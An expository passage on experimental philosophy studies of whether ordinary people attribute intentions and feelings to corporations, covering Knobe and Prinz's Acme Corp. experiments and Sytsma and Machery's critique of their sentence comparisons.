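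Ordinary speakers seem willing to attribute intentions to a company, but not feelings. In experiments published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a company called Acme Corp. sounded. People readily accepted sentences about what Acme intended, wanted or believed, but resisted sentences in which it felt pain or joy. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people use one standard for attributing states such as beliefs and another for attributing conscious experience. According to Knobe, later researchers found the same pattern for Google and God. Others found the effect in Hong Kong, though people there distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals.

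Sytsma and Machery (2008), in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, objected that companies and people differ in what they do as well as in whether they are conscious. A company such as Acme has no hand to pull away from a flame, so someone may find it odd to say that Acme is in pain even if they have no view about its inner life.

Some of the original comparisons were also badly matched. The sentence saying Acme was upset included what it was upset about, while the version with "feeling upset" did not. In later studies with better-matched sentences, the difference between the two kinds of state no longer appeared. Sytsma and Machery, for instance, found no significant difference between "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed".

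The finding that people attribute intentions to companies has held up better than the finding that they refuse to attribute feelings to them. Neither finding helps much in deciding whether a company can suffer. Heider and Simmel's students described triangles as frightened, and someone who calls Microsoft depressed may only mean that its sales are down.
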